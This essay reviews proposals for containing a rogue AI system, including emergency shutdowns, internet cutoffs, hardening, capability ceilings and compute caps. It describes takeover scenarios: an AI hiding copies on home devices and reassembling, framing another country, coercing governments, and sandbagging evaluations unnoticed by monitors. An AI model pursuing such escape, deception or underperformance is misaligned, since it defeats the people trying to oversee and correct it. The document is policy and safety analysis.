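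Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of response once an incident's damage roughly equals the harm the response would cause. If he means damage already done, the response would often come too late. A system in the self-exfiltration window may not have hurt anyone yet, even though cutting a network would work best then. The threshold should depend on the harm people expect if they wait. He also doubts that there are many intermediate classes of response, because an incident that spreads beyond one data centre would probably involve a great many.

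Another weakness of Class 1, which he acknowledges, is that it assumes the system depends on infrastructure the authorities control. A sophisticated system may have spread to consumer devices they can't easily reach.

Containing the system also doesn't remove it. In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, a system hides pieces of itself on thousands of home devices, together with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that governments are restoring the networks, it reassembles the system, which has learned why its first attempt failed. The surest remedy is to leave some of the shutdown in place indefinitely, or to replace the network equipment and computers. Gruetzemacher thinks people are unlikely to do either unless the incident nearly destroyed them. After months of quiet, they would be strongly tempted to reconnect everything, and the system could wait until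 they did.

### A shutdown that society can survive

Gruetzemacher's framework has two kinds of resilience. The first, which includes the robot permissions and power controls, keeps it possible to regain control. The second reduces the harm from people's own emergency measures. He describes the first as keeping the ceiling on incidents below "impossible" and the second as keeping the floor of harm survivable.

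The second kind matters because a switch is useless if nobody dares to use it. Suppose a president fears that a spreading AI system will kill all eight billion people, and thinks a full shutdown has a 50% chance of stopping it. If the shutdown itself would kill 400 million people, ordering it saves lives on average only if the threat is more than 10% likely to be real. If stored food, backup power and medical supplies cut the toll to 40 million, that threshold falls to 1%.

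The lower threshold also saves time. Suppose officials first put the chance at 0.1%, and each day's evidence doubles the odds. They reach 1% after a little over three days and 10% after almost seven. If the system doubles its footholds every 12 hours, it has about 120 times as many when officials reach 10% as when they reach 1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a stock of food could help contain an AI system, by letting leaders act on weaker evidence while there are fewer footholds to remove.

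Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He reports that no state has acted on their findings, and that the public can't tell whether American plans would work if infrastructure were lost across the whole country. He also worries about supplies of medicine, and of natural gas in cold countries in winter.

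He adds that a credible threat to shut off the power could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. The threat wouldn't be credible if the country couldn't survive a month without power, so preparing for a shutdown could reduce the chance of needing one.

His framework leaves out how people would detect an incident and verify its type. These are large omissions, since a Class 2 shutdown requires very high confidence and he concedes that people may not be able to reach it quickly. He also sets aside international politics, although a system spread across many countries would force governments to cooperate or violate one another's sovereignty.

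### Three last resorts

Without such preparation, governments would have to improvise. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three options the United States could use alone and at short notice against a hostile AI system that had spread around the world. He found none of them reliable.

The most drastic form of emergency shutdown is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could burn out electronics below. Near its peak, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse's field tenfold, and data centres may be especially well shielded. A strong pulse covers about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, and the atmosphere would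 need time to recover between them.

Nobody can find out how well this would work without doing it. It could also wreck the power grids and communications that people need to fight the system, while shielded robots kept working. Unless other nuclear powers had agreed to it beforehand, it would look to them like a first strike, and they might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that cutting power to particular data centres would usually be better, if people knew which ones to target.

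Another option is to shut down the internet, which engineers designed to survive the loss of its parts. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- *Removing the directory.* The domain name system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its root servers, nine of them based in the United States. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day. An AI system could simply use the numerical addresses, since names are mainly a convenience for people.
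- *Withdrawing the routes.* If all the largest network companies stopped announcing routes to their networks, most of the internet would become unreachable. Many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable system might find routes through smaller networks.
- *Disconnecting the cables.* More than a thousand exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables carry traffic. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some important cables could disrupt most of it, but satellites and private lines would remain.

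Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. People would still have to find and remove it, organising the search without the internet and without many of the services they depended on.

The third option is to use other AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto infected machines and use up the computing power that the hostile system needed. A hunter/killer AI would track the system down and delete it. Its advantage would be that its operators could give it whole data centres, while the hostile system would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But it might need as much independence as its target to win, and people might then lose control of it too. Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful for removing a system that people had already contained, since cutting off a system's infrastructure would stop it faster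 than the tools could.

Vermeer suggests combining the options, perhaps using counter-AI first, then shutting down the internet, and using the electromagnetic pulse only if everything else fails. The order matters because an internet shutdown would also make it harder for a hunter/killer AI to reach its targets. He doubts even the combination would be enough, and concludes that governments should plan together beforehand and try hard to prevent such a crisis.

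His findings apply to a system that has already spread worldwide, which is the most dangerous corner of Gruetzemacher's grid. He deliberately left out local measures such as isolating networks, which could still stop a system that had just escaped. The paper is strong evidence against relying on a global emergency stop that nobody has prepared. The more hopeful paper that Vermeer wrote with Heitzenrater concerns safeguards built in advance, so the two don't contradict each other.

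### Deciding during an attack

A government also has to know who it is fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played senior advisers to an American president.

At the start of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the advisers learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide, and were taking over factories.

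The advisers' recommendations depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. They couldn't mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

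An obvious strategy for a misaligned system is therefore to make its attack look like another country's. It wouldn't have to fool anyone for long if it could keep spreading while suspicion fell on that country. Even though OpenAI's agents weren't trying to start a war, the company took nine days to connect them to the attack on Hugging Face.

The advisers looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures are useful because governments can take them without waiting for an investigation. In every run, the advisers also wanted a channel for discussing rogue AI with China to be set up before any crisis.

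They were much less sure that they could carry out a shutdown. In all four runs, they questioned whether the United States could shut down such systems at scale. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first or what the side effects would be. Switching off robots would require help from the companies that made them, some of them abroad, and one group pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephones and networks needed to request that help. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for recovery.

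Many participants thought that an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. The exercise is better evidence about how people would make decisions in such a disaster than about how likely one is, because the organisers had written the AI's worldwide spread into the story. The participants, who had relevant experience, were given two hours and a frightening scenario, and they kept asking for plans and equipment that they believed the country didn't have. RAND plans further runs in which participants may get some of these, such as faster attribution, which could show how much each would help.

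### Objections to hardening

If hardening worked, it would protect people from every dangerous AI system, whoever built it, including one that obeys a hostile government or one that anyone can download and strip of its safety training. People would also have less need to rely on one powerful AI system to restrain another, which matters because two AI systems could collude and hardened infrastructure can't. No alignment technique offers all this, which is a good reason to take the RAND work seriously despite its gaps.

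Critics object that many of the proposed safeguards already fail against people. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant even though the plant's control computers weren't connected to the internet. A guard can let someone with a plausible story into a shielded room, and an employee can give away a password that no computer could guess.

In cases like these, the attacker goes around the barrier without breaking any law of physics or mathematics. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect attackers to do this, and argue that such routes are less certain and more likely to expose the attacker. Stuxnet counts against the claim about exposure, because it showed the plant's operators normal readings while it damaged their machines. An easy first test of a hardened plant would be to let skilled human attackers try to break in. If they succeeded, nobody should expect the plant to withstand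 a superintelligence, though their failure wouldn't show that it could.

Time is a more serious problem. If utilities installed hardened equipment only as the old equipment wore out, and each piece lasted twenty years, they would have replaced about 15% after three years. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a common finding of its researchers' work is that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. Whether that is possible depends on how fast AI improves, which the physical limits don't determine.

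Partial hardening can still help with recovery. If a tenth of a country's radio network survives an attack, people can use it to organise repairs. Partial hardening is less useful for preventing an attack, because the attacker can target whatever is left unprotected. A government with only a few years to prepare should therefore begin with what it would need afterwards, such as separate communications, manual controls and food stores.

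Gruetzemacher argues that hardening is politically easier than slowing AI development or solving alignment, and other researchers at RAND favour resilience for similar reasons. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it. It focuses mainly on conflict between states. Gruetzemacher warns that protections designed against human adversaries may not be enough against a hostile AI, so a government could spend heavily on resilience and still be unprepared for a takeover attempt. Politicians who doubt that such an attempt is possible are unlikely to fund the extra protections needed against one.

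The critics also point out that the whole economy would need protection, because an attacker could use self-driving cars as weapons, poison food or water, or cause an accident at a nuclear plant. Gruetzemacher's approach reduces this task to protecting whatever people need to regain control, so they could recover even after losing a great deal else.

But an AI system might not have to destroy people's means of recovery if it could make people too afraid to use them. Suppose it killed 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people, and threatened to kill more if anyone touched its data centres. Governments might obey, even though their shutdown switches still worked. To prevent this, people would have to protect themselves against any attack terrible enough to force a surrender, which puts most of the economy back among the things that need protection.

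The hardest objection to answer is that a superintelligence might use new science to make a weapon that nobody had thought to guard against, as a modern army could if it faced the cavalry of 1825. Encryption would be no defense against such a weapon. One reply is that even a new weapon needs materials, energy and probably experiments, which people could notice. Gruetzemacher proposes monitoring the equipment for engineering organisms and for building objects atom by atom, since many takeover scenarios involve one or the other. This monitoring would help with the dangers that people have already imagined.

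The physical and mathematical limits would hold against any invention that didn't overturn our understanding of them. They can guarantee that a particular message stays secret, or that software alone can't close a particular switch. But we can't use them to identify what other attacks exist, so the claim that recovery can be kept possible "however capable the AI is" holds for a few well-chosen objects and is unproven for society as a whole. Hardening raises containment capacity against the attacks people have thought of, which probably make up a smaller share of the attacks an AI could try as it becomes more capable.

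## Capability ceilings

If people can't keep raising containment capacity, they can still try to keep AI systems below it. A *capability ceiling* is a limit on how capable an AI system developers may build, use internally or release. Supporters of a ceiling can fully accept the objection to severity bounding. They conclude from it that nobody should run a system that people couldn't contain, and they use severity bounding for the failures of weaker systems.

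### Where to set the limit

A developer can limit what it trains, what it uses internally, what it releases, or what its systems may access and do on their own, but each of these limits leaves some failures possible.

| Limit on | What it can prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A dangerous model existing at all | Existing models that become more dangerous with better tools, more copies or more access |
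| Internal use | A model working on the developer's own code, servers or next model | Escapes during training and testing, and theft |
| Public release | Misuse by customers, and widespread dependence on the model | Anything the model does inside the laboratory, and theft |
| Access or autonomy | A capable model reaching what it would need to do serious harm | People who lift the restrictions, and systems that get round them |

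A release limit does not prevent failures by a model already running inside the laboratory. Fortune (2026) reports that one such unreleased model played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased model's failures are still easier to end, because one company can switch off every copy it knows of and no hospital or bank depends on them.

Limits on internal use cover more of the danger, but they require the developer to give up more. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model for long tasks whose internal use OpenAI paused because of its behaviour. OpenAI said the model's work had led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. A company with such a useful model has a strong reason to resume using it.

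Access limits are the easiest to adjust, but the ability stays in the model, so they work only as well as whatever enforces them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, to refuse requests for harmful hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of such requests in tests designed to get round its refusals, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore backs up the refusals with filters and monitoring.

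A limit on training is the most complete capability ceiling, since a model that doesn't exist can't escape or be stolen. But developers have to apply it before they know what the model could do. It also doesn't stop older models from becoming more dangerous if they gain more access or are copied more widely.

### Stopping short of autonomous general intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a ceiling that would stop developers from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. He would still allow a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaGo, which was intelligent enough to beat the best human Go players but played only Go. He would also allow a system that answers questions on any subject but never acts, which is general and perhaps very intelligent, but passive. He thinks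 systems with two of the three properties would need a lot of managing.

He would treat superintelligence more strictly than AGI. To prevent superintelligence, governments would cap the computing used for any AI system, initially at 10^27 arithmetic operations in total and 10^20 per second when the system runs. When he wrote, no model's training had reached the first cap. The second cap limits how fast a system can run and how many connected copies can work together. By his conversions, it corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 10,000 of its newer B200s.

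Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips and the machines that etch them. The chips could also have locks that allow only a small amount of computing before the operator needs new permission. A regulator could then stop a model by withholding permission, without finding every copy, as long as all the copies needed such chips.

For AGI, where Aguirre admits clear definitions are harder, he relies first on liability. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would be responsible for any harm, even if they had not been careless, and executives could face personal and sometimes criminal liability. Developers of systems that lacked one property could escape this stricter treatment. The threat might discourage a cautious company, but a court can't compensate anybody after a takeover. Aguirre says liability is ultimately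 the wrong mechanism for large risks to the public, and he wants licensing to follow, with proof of safety required before development at the highest level.

The limit on autonomy is the hardest part of Aguirre's ceiling to enforce. He concedes that pushing one property very hard tends to raise the others, and that a highly capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. For example, a programmer could repeatedly ask a passive system what to do next and have ordinary software carry out the answers. AI companies have also come much closer to his limit since he proposed it. By OpenAI's account, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That doesn't mean Astra matches the best people at everything, but anyone setting a ceiling on general autonomous systems now has to deal with products that companies already sell. Aguirre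 warned that a capability is exceedingly difficult to roll back once it has spread.

### Proposals for an international halt

Developers could evade one country's ceiling by moving abroad, so Aguirre wants at least China and the United States to decide against superintelligence and then reach an agreement with other countries. The agreement could ban training above a certain size, track AI chips to detect violations, and let people keep using existing systems. It could also restrict research that would make dangerous systems cheaper to build. Such restrictions would be much more intrusive than tracking chips, but without them the ceiling would gradually stop working.

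Governments would have to decide where to set the ceiling. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 proposal for an enforceable pause, lists several options. Governments could freeze every company at its current level, or let the others catch up with the leader. Freezing everyone preserves the leader's advantage, so its rivals have a reason to refuse. Letting them catch up is fairer, but it puts more companies just below the ceiling, where any of them might exceed it. Governments could instead prohibit a particular dangerous ability, which requires good tests, or limit how many chips anyone may hold, which is easier to check but only loosely related to the danger.

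A government can set a capability ceiling without waiting for a treaty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as controlling when AI systems above a specified level appear within a jurisdiction, and suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones, though fairly pessimistic about both. It still argues against dismissing an extraordinary international effort, because political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. That is possible, but a ceiling has to be in place before anyone crosses the dangerous level, and governments may not be persuaded until someone does.

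Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that voluntary pauses can overcome rivalry between states. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival's project that might produce dominance or a loss of control, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could take the form of cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres.

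Such threats could enforce a ceiling between governments that don't trust each other, but each government would have to see what its rivals were building and recognise when it became dangerous. The threats would work better against a sudden bid for dominance than against several countries advancing slowly together, because each small step might seem too minor to justify a war. And if deterrence failed, people might have to contain a dangerous system during a war.

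### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before suitable safeguards are ready. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this exception is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the exception makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when companies have the least time to check their work.

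OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI can continue past either threshold if the required safeguards are in place, so the thresholds don't set a ceiling. On August 7 the company tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in hacking. By September 1 it had concluded that the model had reached that level. Two days later it released Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it has broadly deployed. A small group of testers got the most advanced hacking abilities first, and wider access for defenders was to follow.

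| When in 2026 | What the developer did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held its largest run for longer | It restarted the large run on August 28 |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | It resumed without internet access for the models |
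| Late September | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model | It planned to start in January |

OpenAI made a real sacrifice in a competitive market by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, an unsatisfactory model, but the decision did not stop capability from rising. The model's successor, GPT-6.2, appeared less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company presented it as its most capable model for complex professional projects.

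Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's security overhaul. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found before it resumed training. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

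Chief executive Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay on November 30 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. This is an advantage over OpenAI's pauses, because developers trying to avoid unrecoverable failures can't always wait for a failure before they pause.

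Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one. The post accepts that the company probably moved something, because its share prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month and false statements there carry legal risk. It makes a similar criticism of another new Anthropic rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research into more capable models. Safety research is exempt, but Anthropic decides what counts. Amodei also wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which would at least make the date a matter of law.

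All these measures delay progress until safeguards improve. Amodei believes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, though he agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. Temporary pauses may be all that developers need if careful work is enough at every level of capability, but if there is a level where it stops being enough, pauses only delay when developers pass it.

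OpenAI's policy statement of November 2026 comes closer to a real ceiling. It proposes limiting how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if developers learn to align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limit would rise as people became more capable and more confident in their safeguards. In effect, the ceiling would depend on how well people can contain AI, which is more sensible than tying it to a date but harder to put into practice.

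### Measuring how close a model is

A common measure of an AI agent's ability is its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the dangerous level were 100 hours and horizons doubled every four months, they would grow from 16 hours to 128 within a year, but the test could not reliably distinguish a model at 20 hours from one at 90.

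OpenAI had a similar difficulty with Astra, which scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. A perfect score shows that a model is at least as good as the hardest question requires, but not how much better it is. Because OpenAI also suspected that Astra's training data included some of the test material, it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

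OpenAI's November statement proposes thresholds based on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (lower is better). The company calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ and has published its own progress, despite the commercial sensitivity. Perplexity changes smoothly, so it could be useful where other tests have a top score. But a model that learns through reinforcement learning to plan long attacks could become much more dangerous without predicting text any better. This supports the company's suggestion that developers use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

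A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's safety overview reports that when testers told Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without its monitors noticing. Those results show no sign that it does this unprompted, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a scheming model that recognised a test would have a reason to underperform, and repeating the test would not help if the model recognised it every time.

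A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment suggests basing cheap, practical tests on a few demanding ones, so that a model that fails the cheap tests should also fail the demanding ones. Developers could then save the expensive testing for models that pass. This works well if a model does its best, but if it is holding back, failing a cheap test is only weak evidence that it would fail a demanding one.

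When a mistake could be permanent, it is better to treat a model as above the threshold until the evidence rules this out, as OpenAI did in August. Developers who follow this rule will sometimes hold back a harmless model. This will happen more often as tests get worse at distinguishing strong models, so poor measurement lowers the practical ceiling.

### How long a fixed cap lasts

Limits on computing avoid some of these problems because governments can count chips and arithmetic operations without the model's cooperation. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after three years a fixed amount of computing can do what would have taken 27 times as much at the start. If it improves sixfold a year, the figure is 216.

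| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective computing under a fixed cap after three years | What a cap of 10^27 would have to become to hold it steady |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 16 times as much | 6 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 27 times as much | 4 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 216 times as much | 5 × 10^24 |

The first row uses the rate Aguirre cites for image recognition, and he accepts that a cap would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved that fast. His plan also requires developers to report models that use more than 10^25 operations. With gains of three to six times a year, it would take about 2.6 to 4.2 years before a developer could match a model at the original cap without exceeding the reporting threshold.

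Aguirre's proposal lets governments adjust the cap, so they could keep lowering it. Each reduction would be harder to enforce, because governments would have to monitor smaller groups of chips and eventually some that ordinary consumers own. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year. At that rate, it would fall to about a third of the original after three years and less than 3% after ten.

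The cap might slow these gains if researchers need very large experiments to find them. An agreement could also restrict the research directly, but such a ban would be hard to verify because a few people can test a more efficient method on modest hardware and keep the result secret. A fixed cap is therefore best suited to gaining a few years, which could still be valuable if people used the time to make AI systems trustworthy or improve their ability to contain them.

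### Developers outside the ceiling

A ceiling that covers only the leading companies may provide even less time. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that open models were about four months behind the leading ones in 2026. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leaders stopped at a safe level and everyone else continued at the same pace, an open model would reach that level in about four months and then pass it. Anthropic's six weeks are roughly a third of that four-month lag.

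Followers might slow down if the leaders stopped, however. Followers can copy methods that the leaders have already shown to work, and train on the output of the leaders' models. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have to do more of the research themselves, so a partial ceiling could last longer than the lag, perhaps much longer if the followers also had trouble getting chips.

Open models are especially hard to bring back under a ceiling because anyone may have a copy. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it runs itself can shut the model down, but if it has published the weights, it also has to ask everyone who downloaded them to delete them. A ceiling on open release would therefore need to be lower than a ceiling on internal use.

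The risk that someone exceeds the ceiling also grows with the number of developers. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of exceeding it in a given year, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. This supports proposals to limit who can hold large numbers of chips, because ten organisations are easier to watch than a thousand. Such limits also concentrate power in the organisations still allowed to hold them.

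### Whether a ceiling is just prevention

Critics can object that relying on a capability ceiling gives up the original argument for severity bounding, which was that bounding would help when prevention failed. If severity bounding works only as long as nobody builds a system above containment capacity, people again depend on preventing one particular failure, and they can't recover if it happens.

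Suppose serious failures below the ceiling happen once every five years and have a 0.1% chance of ending in takeover. Suppose also that each year there is a 2% chance that somebody runs a system beyond containment capacity, and that this ends in takeover half the time. The yearly risk is then

0.2 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0102,

and the chance of surviving fifty years is about 60%. Making recovery from ordinary failures ten times more reliable leaves that figure at 60%. Making the ceiling ten times more reliable raises it to 94%. On these figures the critics are right about where most of the danger lies. Severity bounding still makes the ceiling worth having, since without it the failures below the ceiling could be catastrophic as well.

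The reply is that a ceiling can be set well below the limit of what people can contain. If a developer then exceeds the ceiling slightly, people can still stop the resulting system and restore the ceiling. The gap between the ceiling and that limit is a *safety margin*, which lets people apply severity bounding to failures of the ceiling itself.

Engineers design bridges this way, so that a bridge holds even when a lorry slightly exceeds the posted weight limit. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can safely test containment until it fails, the way engineers can test steel.

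Restoring the ceiling is most plausible while the model is still inside one company. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes when its monitoring flags something worrying. Staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. The company has also built a control room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But these steps depend on somebody realising that the model has become too capable.

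### How wide the margin must be

The margin has to cover whatever could happen between a system passing the ceiling and people stopping it, as well as errors in estimating the system's capability and people's capacity to contain it. As a rough illustration, capability can be treated as a single number that doubles every four months.

| What the margin has to cover | Assumption | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
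| Progress before anyone notices the breach | 3 months | 0.75 |
| Progress while people decide and enforce | 5 months | 1.25 |
| Tests that understate the system's ability | It is twice as capable as it seems | 1 |
| Overconfidence about containment | Containment capacity is a quarter of the estimate | 2 |
| Total | | 5 |

Five doublings are a 32-fold increase, or 20 months of progress. If people believed that containment would fail at a level of 320, they would have to set the ceiling at 10. The four problems may not all happen at once, but a misaligned system could wait until several did.

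The margin must be wider if AI speeds up its own development. If capability doubled every month and people took just as long to respond, the first two rows would add up to eight doublings instead of two. The total would be 11 doublings, a factor of about 2,000. A margin that is comfortable at today's pace could become too small even if the ceiling, tests and emergency plans stayed the same.

The size of likely breaches also matters. Suppose accidental breaches happen once a decade, overshoot by one doubling on average, with large overshoots much rarer than small ones (an exponential distribution), and end in takeover whenever they exceed the margin. With a margin of two doublings, 14% of breaches exceed it and the chance of surviving fifty years is about 51%. With a margin of five doublings, fewer than 1% exceed it and the chance of survival is 97%.

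This protection is much weaker against a deliberate breach. A government that secretly decides to build a superintelligence won't stop one doubling above the limit. The useful measure for such a project is *breakout time*, which in nuclear arms control means how long a country would need to build a weapon after deciding to. For AI, it would be the time needed to get from the ceiling to a system that people couldn't contain. Inspectors would have to discover and stop the project in that time.

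Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^28 operations to train, and no one may own a cluster that performs more than 10^20 a second. The training would take a little over three years, which gives inspectors plenty of time. But if training became six times more efficient each year, after two years it would take only 32 days. If it became three times more efficient each year, it would take about four months. Inspectors who visited twice a year could miss either project, even if every country had obeyed the limit on chips until then.

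With a wide margin, people also lose the benefits of systems that exceed the ceiling but could still be contained. If containment capacity is only slightly above today's models, a 20-month margin would put the ceiling below systems that companies released in early 2025, and governments would have to withdraw products that millions of people use. If containment capacity is far above today's models, developers may still be able to build more capable systems and keep the margin.

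Nobody knows which is true, and this uncertainty takes up much of the margin. In the example, noticing every breach immediately would save three months of progress, while cutting the possible error in estimates of containment capacity from a factor of four to a factor of two would save four months. Governments could reduce that error by rehearsing shutdowns and having skilled teams attack their defenses, though these exercises would reveal little about systems far more capable than the teams.
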